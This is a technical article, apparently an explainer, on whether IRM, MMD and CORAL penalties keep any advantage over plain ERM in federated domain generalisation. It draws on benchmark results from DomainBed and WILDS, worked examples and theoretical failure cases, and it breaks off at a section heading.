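# Invariant risk minimisation and related penalties in federated learning: do they keep their advantage over plain training?

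## Environments, clients and the penalties

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty and correlation alignment (CORAL) are methods for training a model on data from several sources so that it also works on data from a new source. Each adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective. Researchers developed all three for data held in one place. In federated learning, the data stays where it was collected, on phones or in hospitals, and only model updates are shared. A penalty that helps when the data is held in one place may not help in federated learning.

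Suppose several hospitals want a shared model that detects a disease in medical images. Their scanners differ, and privacy rules keep the images on site. The model must also work in a hospital that joins next year with a scanner none of the others has. *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization* (Bai, Bagchi and Inouye, 2023) uses much the same example because it involves two difficulties that can also occur separately. The data differs among the parties that train the model, and it differs again between training and use.

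An environment, or domain, is a source of data with its own distribution: one hospital, one camera, one drawing style. A client is a party in federated training that keeps its data and sends only model updates. Write $X^e$ for the inputs in environment $e$, $Y^e$ for the labels, and $\ell$ for the loss, which measures the error on one example. The risk of a model $f$ in that environment is its expected loss there:

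$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big].$$

Plain training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all $n$ training examples, ignores where each came from, and looks for the model with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_f \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

This objective does not distinguish a lasting regularity from a local one. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced IRM, illustrates the danger with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model can reach a low training error by classifying the background. It then fails on a cow on a beach. Pooling the data hides how such links differ between environments. If pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% from another, the link between cows and green varies, while the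 link between cows and their shape does not. In the hospital case, traces of the scanner in the image could mislead the model in the same way as the pasture.

### Two kinds of test

What counts as success depends on the test. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) present *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in real use. They describe training and test data as mixtures of domains and distinguish two ways the mixtures can differ.

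In an unseen-domain test the two sets of domains do not overlap, and the score is usually the average over the test data. Training for such a test goes by the name of domain generalisation. One of the WILDS datasets, Camelyon17, has tissue slides from five hospitals, and the task is to find tumours in a hospital that contributed no training slides. ERM reached 93.2% accuracy on new slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on the unseen one. (Part of such a drop may come from harder slides, as Koh and colleagues warn about comparisons of this type.)

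In a known-group test, also called a test of subpopulation shift, the test data contains only groups that were present in training, but in different proportions. The score is usually the model's score on the group where it does worst. In the CivilComments dataset, the task is to detect toxic online comments, and the domains are demographic groups. ERM had an average accuracy of 92.2% on this dataset, but 56.0% on the worst group.

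The two cases need different remedies. A small group contributes little to an average loss, so giving it more weight can help by itself. GroupDRO, which serves as a comparison later, gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss and does not match features. A hospital that supplied no data has no loss to weight, so the model has to rely on something that hospital shares with the hospitals that did. The penalties are meant to make the model do this.

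### Invariant risk minimisation

For IRM it helps to cut the model in two. A featuriser $\Phi$ turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns features into a prediction, so that $f = w \circ \Phi$. The aim is to find features for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues write this as

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \ \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

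The problem has two levels. The outer level minimises total risk over features and a classifier. The inner level requires that, in each environment, no other classifier $\bar w$ would do better on the same features. For the usual losses (squared error and cross-entropy), this means that a given feature value goes with the same expected label in every environment. If a scan's features indicate a 30% chance of disease in one hospital, they must indicate 30% in the others.

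The same paper illustrates the condition with a small example. $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the target $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. So $X_1$ is a cause of the target and $X_2$ is an effect. The value of $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Least-squares regression on both inputs gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. ERM on an equal pool of the two gives $X_2$ a weight of 15/16 and $X_1$ a weight of 1/16. This is the best predictor for the training data, but it predicts badly in a new environment where something else disturbs $X_2$. Regression on $X_1$ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both environments, and would do so for any other value of $\sigma^2$.

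The two-level problem is too costly to solve directly for a neural network, since each constraint is an optimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraints with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi} \ \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \beta \, \big\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big].$$

Here $\Phi$ produces the prediction itself, and $w$ has shrunk to a single number that multiplies the prediction and stays at 1. The gradient $\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}$ is the slope of the risk as $w$ moves away from 1. A slope of zero means that, for a convex loss, no rescaling of the predictions would lower the risk in that environment. A slope other than zero means that this environment would be better off with a different classifier. The weight $\beta \ge 0$ sets the price of that disagreement, and at $\beta = 0$ only the risks remain, as in plain training. (The original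 paper writes this weight as $\lambda$, a letter that the federated benchmark of Bai and colleagues uses for something else.)

The classifier $w$ is fixed because training could otherwise shrink the features and enlarge $w$ by the same factor, which would drive the penalty to zero without changing the predictions. Arjovsky and colleagues also considered a more obvious penalty, the distance between the shared classifier and each environment's own best one. They found that in the example above, that distance jumps at the solution they wanted, while the squared slope is smooth there.

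The example also shows the penalty at work. Take predictors of the form $aX_1 + bX_2$ with squared error. The slope is then zero in an environment when

$$b^2 + \sigma^2\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) = 0.$$

For this to hold at both $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$, $b$ must be 0 and $a$ must be 0 or 1. The solution is then either the causal predictor $X_1$ or the constant zero, and the risk term rules out the constant. Two environments are enough to identify the causal predictor here, but this is not guaranteed with neural networks. The IRMv1 penalty can also be zero for predictors that are not invariant, regardless of where the data is stored.

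### Matching features: MMD and CORAL

The other two penalties compare only the features across domains, not their relation to the labels. They are designed to give the featuriser's output the same distribution in every domain, so that nobody could tell from the features which hospital a scan came from.

MMD began as a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference in expectations over a class of smooth functions, namely the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. In plainer words: look for a smooth function that is high on average on one sample and low on the other. If even the best such function has nearly equal averages, the samples are alike. No actual search is necessary, because the squared distance has a closed form in terms of a kernel $k(a,b)$,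 a function that scores how similar two points are. For feature distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(Z,Z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(V,V')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(Z,V)],$$

where $Z$ and $Z'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $V$ and $V'$ independent draws from $Q$. The first two terms are the average similarity of two scans from the same hospital, and the last is the average similarity across hospitals. With a Gaussian kernel, as *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) notes, MMD behaves as a metric, which means that it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. During training, averages over small batches replace the expectations, and the objective becomes

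$$\min_{w,\Phi} \ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi) + \beta \sum_{e<e'} \text{MMD}^2\big(\Phi(X^e), \Phi(X^{e'})\big),$$

with one term for each pair of domains.

CORAL is a cruder comparison of the same kind. Let $C_e$ be the covariance matrix of the $d$ features in domain $e$, which records how much each feature varies and how features vary together. The penalty that Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, introduced for neural networks is

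$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\| C_e - C_{e'} \|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. It takes the place of the MMD term in the objective above. Two domains can have equal covariances and still differ in every other respect, so CORAL captures less than MMD with a Gaussian kernel. Sun and Saenko liken it to MMD with a polynomial kernel.

They designed it for domain adaptation, an easier problem in which unlabelled images from the target domain are available during training. Domain generalisation provides no such images, so the method has to compare the training domains with one another. The versions in WILDS and in DomainBed, the test suite introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), match feature means as well as covariances.

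Neither penalty is useful without the risk term. Sun and Saenko point out that a network could map every image to a single point, which would make the CORAL penalty zero and classification impossible. They set the penalty's weight so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. When they set it to zero for one pair of domains, the distance between the covariances grew to at least 100 times what it was with the penalty. Ordinary training can evidently push domains apart, and the penalty keeps them closer together, but this does not establish whether predictions improve in a third domain.

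IRM keeps the relation of label to features constant, whereas MMD and CORAL keep the distribution of features constant, and these aims can conflict. In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the causal feature $X_1$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Its IRMv1 penalty is 0, but its CORAL penalty is $\frac14(10-20)^2 = 25$, so a heavy enough weight on CORAL would drive the model away from the feature that IRM selects. Arjovsky and colleagues use the example to argue that matching feature distributions can enforce the wrong type of invariance. Similarly, if one hospital is a referral centre with sicker patients, a feature that tracks the disease well should have a different distribution there. If the patients are alike and only the scanners differ, matching features is a sensible way to remove the scanner's effect. Choosing a penalty therefore means assuming what the next hospital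 will have in common with the present ones, and nobody can check that assumption without data from that hospital.

### Federated averaging and client drift

All the objectives so far assume that one computer can read all the data. The standard way to train without that is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Let client $k$ hold $n_k$ of the $n$ examples, and let $F_k(\theta)$ be the average loss on those examples of a model with parameters $\theta$. The objective is

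$$\min_\theta \ \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, F_k(\theta),$$

which is the ERM objective again, with the sum sorted by client. One round goes as follows.

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients and sends each of them the current model $\theta_t$.
2. Each of these clients splits its data into small batches and takes a gradient step on each batch in turn, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \ell$, where $\eta$ is the step size. It may pass through its data several times.
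3. Each client sends back its new model $\theta^k_{t+1}$. The data stays put.
4. The server averages the returned models, with weights in proportion to the clients' numbers of examples, and the result is $\theta_{t+1}$.

If all clients take part and each takes one step on its full data, the round is identical to one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. Clients take more local steps to save communication, which is the scarce resource when clients are phones. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds that way. The common starting point in step 1 matters too. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models, the average was better than either model if the two had been trained from a shared start, but bad if they had been trained from different random starts.

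When the clients' data differs, local steps move each client's model towards the optimum of that client's own loss, and the models move apart until the next averaging, which is called client drift. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, attribute the harm from drift to the server's average moving towards the average of the clients' optima, which is generally not the optimum of the average loss. For example, take two clients of equal size and a model with one parameter, and let the losses be $\theta^2$ and $9(\theta-10)^2$. The average loss is lowest at $\theta = 9$, where it is 45. The clients' own optima are 0 and 10, so if both train to the end before they report, the server gets $\theta = 5$ in every round, with an average loss of 125.

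Karimireddy and colleagues prove that drift slows FedAvg down even if every client takes part in every round and computes exact gradients. Smaller local steps reduce drift but also slow progress. Their algorithm, SCAFFOLD, corrects each local step by an estimate of the difference between the client's direction and the average direction of all clients.

If drift were completely eliminated, FedAvg would reach the solution of pooled ERM, including any reliance on the scanner or the pasture. Drift makes it harder to reach the optimum of the training objective, whereas the penalties exist because that optimum may be the wrong solution. A federated method for the new hospital has to deal with both problems.

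### Clients and domains need not coincide

In general, each client holds some mixture of domains. According to Bai and colleagues, earlier evaluations of federated domain generalisation treated clients and domains as the same thing, with as many clients as domains. There are three cases to distinguish.

- **One domain per client.** Each hospital has one type of scanner, and no two hospitals have the same type.
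- **Several domains per client.** A large hospital runs several imaging centres with different equipment. In the benchmark of Bai and colleagues, 100 clients share the code of 5,477 software repositories, each repository a domain, which comes to about 55 per client if no repository is split.
- **One domain over many clients.** Hundreds of small clinics own the same scanner. The benchmark's version of PACS, a set of images in different styles, has two training domains, cartoons and sketches, spread over 100 clients.

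Mixtures of these are possible. The benchmark controls them with a setting $\lambda$, which runs from 1, where every client has the same mix of domains, to 0, where the domains are separated across clients as much as the numbers of clients and domains allow.

The cases matter for the penalties because a client can compare only the domains it holds. A local penalty uses the domains on one client and fits into step 2 of FedAvg without further changes. A client with a single domain cannot compute an MMD or CORAL penalty, because both compare two distributions. A cross-client penalty compares domains on different clients, so the clients must share more than ordinary model updates, or the server must use those updates in a new way.

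### The question in numbers

A penalised model will often score lower in federated training than with pooled data. That alone does not answer whether the penalty has lost its advantage, since ERM may have lost just as much. The answer takes four scores on the same test:

$$G_{\text{pooled}} = A^{\text{pooled}}_{\text{penalty}} - A^{\text{pooled}}_{\text{ERM}}, \qquad G_{\text{split}} = A^{\text{split}}_{\text{penalty}} - A^{\text{split}}_{\text{ERM}},$$

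where $A$ is accuracy (or whatever measure the dataset uses) and the split version of ERM is FedAvg with no penalty. Suppose ERM falls from 80% to 60% when the data moves to separate clients, and a penalised model falls from 85% to 65%. The penalised model has lost 20 points, and the penalty is worth exactly what it was before. Had the penalised model fallen to 55%, the penalty would have become a handicap. The penalties keep their advantage if $G_{\text{pooled}}$ is positive in the first place and $G_{\text{split}}$ is not much smaller.

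## The record with all data in one place

$G_{\text{pooled}}$ is the penalties' gain over ERM when one computer holds all the data. If it isn't positive, the penalties have no advantage to lose in federated learning. For years this gain was hard to judge because each new algorithm was tested with its own datasets, networks and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare the algorithms under equal conditions, and found that a carefully tuned ERM matched the best results in the literature.

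### Unseen domains

DomainBed contains seven image datasets. Two are synthetic sets of handwritten digits that differ in colour or rotation. The other five consist of photographs, drawings and camera-trap pictures, and each has four to six domains. Each domain serves in turn as the unseen test domain. The fourteen algorithms include ERM, IRM, MMD, CORAL and GroupDRO, and on the five non-synthetic datasets they all start from the same ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for every algorithm and test domain. They repeated the study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

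The experimenter then has to pick one of the 20 models without data from the test domain. DomainBed compares three selection rules. Training-domain validation picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out validation holds out each training domain in turn, picks the settings that do best on the held-out domains, and retrains on all the training domains. An oracle rule uses held-out images from the test domain, which nobody could do in practice. The average accuracies over the seven datasets, in per cent, were as follows.

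| Selection rule | ERM | CORAL | MMD | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6 | 67.5 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 64.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.2 | 65.0 | 60.7 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| Oracle | 68.7 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 66.9 | 67.9 |

CORAL ranks first of the fourteen algorithms under each model-selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's best-known conclusion is that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point. This holds for training-domain and oracle validation, but CORAL leads by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. They found none of the improvements statistically significant, and they advise practitioners to use either ERM or CORAL. CORAL's lead is also small compared with the effect of other choices, such as replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50, which raised ERM's average by 3.7 points.

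IRM and MMD finished below ERM under every rule, largely because of one dataset, DomainNet. Under training-domain validation, MMD scored 23.4% on DomainNet (standard error 9.5) and ERM scored 40.9%, so some of MMD's training runs probably collapsed. Without DomainNet, both penalties would be within a point of ERM under that rule. But a tie with ERM is weak evidence for a penalty, because the search can choose a penalty weight near zero, which makes the algorithm behave like ERM.

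On Colored MNIST, IRM led ERM by ten points under the oracle rule but by only half a point under training-domain validation. A useful setting existed, but validation on the training domains couldn't identify it. Model selection is still an open problem. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses 540 training runs, with ERM, CORAL, IRM and two other algorithms, to study which checkpoint of a run to keep.

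DomainBed's domains are arguably few and artificial. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves remark that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some labelled cartoons. WILDS has distribution shifts from real applications, and most of its datasets have many more domains. Koh and colleagues tuned the penalties on validation domains that were in neither the training nor the test data. The table gives their results for most of the image and text datasets (accuracy in per cent, except macro F1 for iWildCam).

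| Dataset | Test | ERM | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (animals) | unseen cameras | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | unseen hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | unseen batches | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | later years, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Amazon (reviews) | unseen users, 10th percentile | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
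| Py150 (code) | unseen repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | known groups, worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Koh and colleagues tested IRM and CORAL on eight datasets that involve unseen domains, including two that the table omits. IRM scored below ERM on all eight. CORAL scored below ERM on all but iWildCam, where it gained 1.8 points. Several of these differences are small, and on Camelyon17 the scores vary by six to eight points between repeated runs. However, IRM's shortfalls on iWildCam and RxRx1 are too large to be explained by variation between runs.

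### Known groups

The last row shows a gain that the other rows lack, about ten points for both penalties on the worst-served group, but Koh and colleagues attribute it to how the training comments were sampled. They divided the comments into four groups, according to whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions Black identity, and their versions of CORAL and IRM draw equally from each group during training. The same sampling without any penalty reached 66.2%. CORAL scored 0.6 points below that baseline and IRM 0.1 points above it. A simpler scheme, which only balanced toxic and non-toxic comments, reached 69.2%, close to GroupDRO's 70.0%.

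Tuning had also selected the lowest available penalty weight for both methods. The choice of groups may be part of the reason. Each group contains only toxic or only non-toxic comments, so a penalty that makes all four groups look alike would remove the difference the classifier needs.

*eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) also confuses the effect of the penalty with that of sampling. On Waterbirds, where birds appear against land or water backgrounds, it reports worst-group accuracies of 23.7% for ERM, 84.4% for IRM, 85.6% for MMD and 85.4% for CORAL. But ERM drew its training images at random, while the penalised models drew equally from every environment, so the gap of about 60 points cannot be attributed to the penalties alone. On the harder version of Spawrious, a synthetic dataset of dogs against changing backgrounds, ERM averaged 77.4%, ahead of CORAL (76.7%),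 MMD (76.6%) and IRM (64.7%), even though the penalised models again had balanced sampling. On the easier version, all three penalties were about two points ahead of ERM.

### How many environments IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found that the wrong predictor can score better on IRM's objective than the right one, even with unlimited data from each environment. Poor tuning or unsuitable datasets could also explain IRM's record, but the assumption of unlimited data excludes both from their analysis.

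In their model the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and two sets of hidden features depend on it. The invariant features $z_c$ depend on the label in the same way in every environment. The $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ have mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, both of which change between environments. In the hospital case, $z_c$ would be signs of the disease and $z_e$ would be traces of the scanner that happen to correlate with the disease. The image is a function of both $z_c$ and $z_e$.

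Suppose first that this function and the featuriser are linear, with $E$ training environments. If $E > d_e$, under mild conditions every non-trivial solution that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the environmental features. If $E \le d_e$, IRM relies on them, for the following reason.

1. Combine the environmental features into a single number $p^\top z_e$, where $p$ is a vector of length 1. In environment $e$ this number has mean $y\,p^\top\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$.
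2. The best classifier for that environment gives it the weight $2p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$.
3. IRM demands the same weight everywhere, so $p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ must equal one constant in all environments. These are $E$ linear equations in $d_e$ unknowns. They have a solution whenever $E \le d_e$ and the means are linearly independent.
4. A predictor that uses this number as well as $z_c$ satisfies the constraint and has more information than one that uses $z_c$ alone. Its training risk is lower, so IRM prefers it.

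For example, suppose two hospitals' scans each contain two scanner traces, each with variance 1. The traces have means $(2y, y)$ in one hospital and $(y, 2y)$ in the other. Each trace relates differently to the disease in the two hospitals, but their sum has mean $3y$ in both and passes IRM's test. Adding a third training hospital with means $(3y, y)$ would rule out the sum, and no other combination would work for all three. Without that third hospital, the model may rely on the sum and then be used in a new hospital with means $(-2y, -y)$, where the sum has mean $-3y$ and its relation to the disease is reversed.

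Nobody knows $d_e$ for real images, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect it to be far larger than the number of environments. No DomainBed dataset has more than five training domains.

Neural networks are not linear, and for them even $E > d_e$ gives no guarantee. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a featuriser that outputs only $z_c$ for inputs close to the training data and both $z_c$ and $z_e$ for all others. "Close" means inside a ball around one of the training means. With many features, nearly all samples from an environment lie at about the same distance from its mean, so the balls miss at most a fraction

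$$\exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

of the training data, where $\epsilon > 1$ sets their radius. For $d_e = 1000$ and $\epsilon = 1.5$ this is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so on any realistic dataset the construction looks perfectly invariant. In a new environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, almost every input falls outside the balls, and the model predicts exactly as ERM would. If the environmental cues are strongly reversed there, it is wrong on nearly all inputs.

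This proves that such a solution exists, but not that training would find it. A network that has learned to ignore the scanner on all its training images might well ignore it on other images too, but the objective does not encourage this.

### When a zero penalty is misleading

IRMv1's penalty is also weaker than the condition in IRM's definition. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show this in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* with an example that has two input bits. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. In every environment, the first bit, $X_1$, is $Y$ with a 10% chance of being flipped. The second bit, $X_2$, is $Y$ flipped with probability $r$, which is $0.2$ in one training environment and $0.25$ in the other. An invariant predictor should use $X_1$ alone.

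Let the model output $a$ when both bits are $+1$, and $b$ when $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = -1$, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. With squared error, the slope in the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

$$a^2(0.9 - 0.8r) + b^2(0.1 + 0.8r) = a(0.9 - r) + b(r - 0.1).$$

Both sides are linear in $r$, so if the equation holds for two values of $r$, it holds for all of them, and adding more environments of this kind does not eliminate any solutions. Matching the terms in $r$ gives $0.8(b^2 - a^2) = b - a$, so either $a = b$ or $a + b = 1.25$. If $a = b$, the solutions are the constant zero and the invariant predictor, $a = b = 0.8$. If $a + b = 1.25$, the solutions are $a \approx 0.956$ with $b \approx 0.294$ and the same values exchanged. These last two solutions use $X_2$, but their penalty is still zero in every environment.

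The penalty measures only whether rescaling all predictions at once would lower the risk. The predictor with $a \approx 0.956$ is too confident when the bits agree and not confident enough when they differ, and the two errors cancel. It would fail IRM's full definition, which applies to each feature value separately.

| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Loss at $r=0.2$ | Loss at $r=0.25$ | Loss at $r=0.9$ |
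|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Invariant | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\beta$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 chooses the solution with the lowest training loss among the four with zero penalty. Here, that solution depends on $X_2$ even more than ERM's does, and it has the highest loss of the three when the cue reverses at $r = 0.9$. But the penalty leads to the invariant predictor when $X_1$ has 25% flips and the training environments have $r = 0.1$ and $r = 0.2$, as in the original IRM experiments. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on an image version of the case where IRMv1 fails, IRMv1 and ERM did about equally poorly.

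### What would restore the guarantee

Theoretical results identify some conditions under which IRM works. In the linear model, having more environments than environmental features is enough. Kamath and colleagues consider environments that vary analytically (a strong form of smoothness) with some underlying parameter. They show that if inputs and labels take finitely many values, almost any two training environments are enough for IRM's full definition to identify what is invariant across all the environments. Their proof for the weaker condition behind IRMv1 requires a continuum of environments. They also cite an argument by Ahuja, Wang and others that IRM can beat ERM only where the environments overlap substantially. *Moment Alignment* (2025) similarly summarises this line of work as showing that IRM and its variants do not improve on ERM unless the test domains are similar enough to the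 training domains. This condition is awkward because IRM is meant for test domains that differ from the training domains.

These results all assume exact distributions, and finite samples make the problem worse. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the penalty leads to the right predictor and changed the flip rates by at most half a percentage point, as sampling noise might. After that change, the only predictor with zero penalty in all three was the one that always outputs zero. In practice $\beta$ has to be large enough to have an effect but small enough to tolerate noise. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

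*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) replaces IRM's condition with one called MRI, which keeps the average feature for a given label constant instead of the average label for a given feature. On one of the paper's synthetic classification problems, ERM had a test risk of 1.16, an oracle had 0.47, and MRI came within 0.01 of the oracle. IRMv1 had a risk of 0.69 in both training and testing, which is $\ln 2$, the loss of a model that always predicts 50%. It improved to 0.51 with a different optimisation method, so part of its failure came from the training procedure. However, these problems have planted cues of a known form, and success on them does not necessarily carry over to tissue slides or camera traps.

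### Newer comparisons and larger models

In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), CORAL again leads the other two penalties, this time with MMD ahead of IRM. On PACS, CORAL averages 83.5%, MMD 81.4% and IRM 81.1%. On Office-Home, another DomainBed dataset, CORAL averages 66.0%, MMD 60.1% and IRM 58.2%.

For text, *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) measures how far the F1 score falls when a sentiment classifier moves to a new kind of text. On the hardest transfer, to the tweets of Sentiment140, F1 fell by 0.238 with IRM, 0.240 with plain BERT and 0.271 with plain RoBERTa (two pretrained language models). IRM's result varied by 0.036 between random seeds, more than its lead over either model. A model can also show a smaller fall without scoring higher on the tweets, if it scores lower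 on the kind of text it was trained on.

The most thorough recent comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers models that combine video, sound and other signals. Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialised methods, and describe the gains over ERM as marginal. None of the eight is IRM, MMD or CORAL. The closest is JAT, which uses adversarial training to keep the features from revealing the domain. When models are trained on several domains, JAT beats ERM on all ten average accuracies, by 0.5 to 4.1 points. In machine fault diagnosis, another method, MOOSA, reaches 78.2% against ERM's 69.9%. "Marginal" seems to understate these gains, although no single method leads everywhere and none of the gains come from the penalties studied here.

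Large pretrained models have raised accuracy more than any penalty has. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) extracts image features with a frozen CLIP model, which was trained on captioned images, and fits a logistic regression to the pooled training domains. With the largest CLIP model, this reaches 98.6% on PACS, compared with 85.5% for ERM and 86.2% for CORAL on DomainBed's ResNet-50. A penalty could add at most 1.4 points to the CLIP result, and giving the classifier information about the domain added nothing. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) also reports that many domain generalisation methods do not consistently beat ERM under fair model selection, while combining several models often improves results substantially.

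A model pretrained on a large part of the web has probably seen many sketches and cartoons like those in PACS, so a score of 98.6% on PACS does not show that it can handle unseen domains. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) therefore divided DomainBed's test images by how well the pretrained model had already learned them. Recent methods did very well on the images it had learned well, but every method they tested struggled on the rest. Images from a new hospital's scanner could easily be among those the model has not learned well.

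## What splitting the data does to each penalty

On unseen domains, the penalties improve little, if at all, on ERM even with pooled data. In federated training, a client may not even have the data needed to compute a penalty. The formulas show which penalties a client can compute alone and what it would have to send for the others.

### IRMv1 is a sum over environments

Write $g_e = \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0} R^e(w\cdot\Phi)$ for the slope in the IRMv1 penalty. The objective is then

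$$\sum_e \big[ R^e(\Phi) + \beta\, g_e^2 \big],$$

and each bracket uses the data of one environment only. If client $k$ holds environment $k$ and nothing else, it can compute its own bracket, and the clients' brackets add up to the pooled objective. So, as with plain FedAvg, a round in which every client takes one step on its full data equals one step of gradient descent on the pooled objective, and the clients send only their models. (FedAvg gives larger clients more weight, while IRMv1 counts all environments equally, so the server has to average with equal weights.)

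Tang, Guo and Zhang (2022) likewise observe in *Exploiting Personalized Invariance for Better Out-of-distribution Generalization in Federated Learning* that the IRM objective "can be naturally decomposed into N subproblems", one for each client. *FL Games* (2022) also treats each client as an environment, and turns training into a game in which each client is a player with its own objective.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023) state in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Federated Learning via Implicit Invariant Relationships* that IRM requires clients to share data or representations, but IRMv1 does not require this when each client has one environment. Bai and colleagues state that all the pooled-data methods they adapted, including IRM, reduce to ordinary federated training when a client has only one domain. That is true of MMD and CORAL, but the IRMv1 term for a single environment is generally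 not zero. Their benchmark therefore has no IRM results for single-domain clients, the case algebraically most favourable to IRM.

*Invariant Federated Learning for Edge Intelligence* (Hao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces FedIPG, which penalises the squared inner product of the local gradient and the model's parameters, $\langle \nabla R_k(\theta), \theta\rangle^2$. For a linear model this is the IRMv1 penalty, because scaling the parameters scales the predictions by the same factor. In a network of $L$ layers with ReLU activations and no bias terms, scaling all parameters by $w$ multiplies the output by $w^L$, so the inner product is $L$ times the IRMv1 slope. FedIPG adds no communication, and its clients take one gradient step per round.

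### Several local steps

With many local steps per round, the IRMv1 penalty can lose its effect. Within a single environment, the model with the lowest risk already has a slope $g_k$ of zero, since otherwise rescaling its predictions would lower the risk further. So for any $\beta$, a client that minimises $R^k + \beta g_k^2$ arrives at the same model as one that minimises $R^k$ alone.

In the earlier example, $X_1$ is the cause, $X_2$ is the effect, and $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Suppose each environment is now on its own client. With a large $\beta$, pooled IRMv1 gives $X_2$ a weight near 0. But if both clients train to convergence before they report, they return weights on $X_2$ of 0.91 and 0.95, whatever $\beta$ is. The server averages these to 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 from pooled ERM.

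The geometry explains why. Arjovsky and colleagues note that, with squared error, the linear predictors with zero slope in one environment form an ellipsoid. Here each client's ellipsoid is an ellipse in the plane of the two weights that passes through the causal predictor and the client's own ERM solution. With pooled data, only the points where the two ellipses meet have zero penalty. A client on its own can move along its ellipse from the causal predictor to its ERM solution, steadily reducing its risk while the penalty stays at zero.

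A few small local steps do much less damage than training to the end. Tang and colleagues prove that their federated IRM converges with $R$ local steps per round, but the proof requires a local step size that shrinks faster than $1/R$, so the total distance a client may move in a round falls as $R$ grows. Two of the three terms in their error bound also increase with $R$, so the theorem does not support taking more than one step. Because this is an upper bound, training may do better in practice.

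### Mixed data on one client

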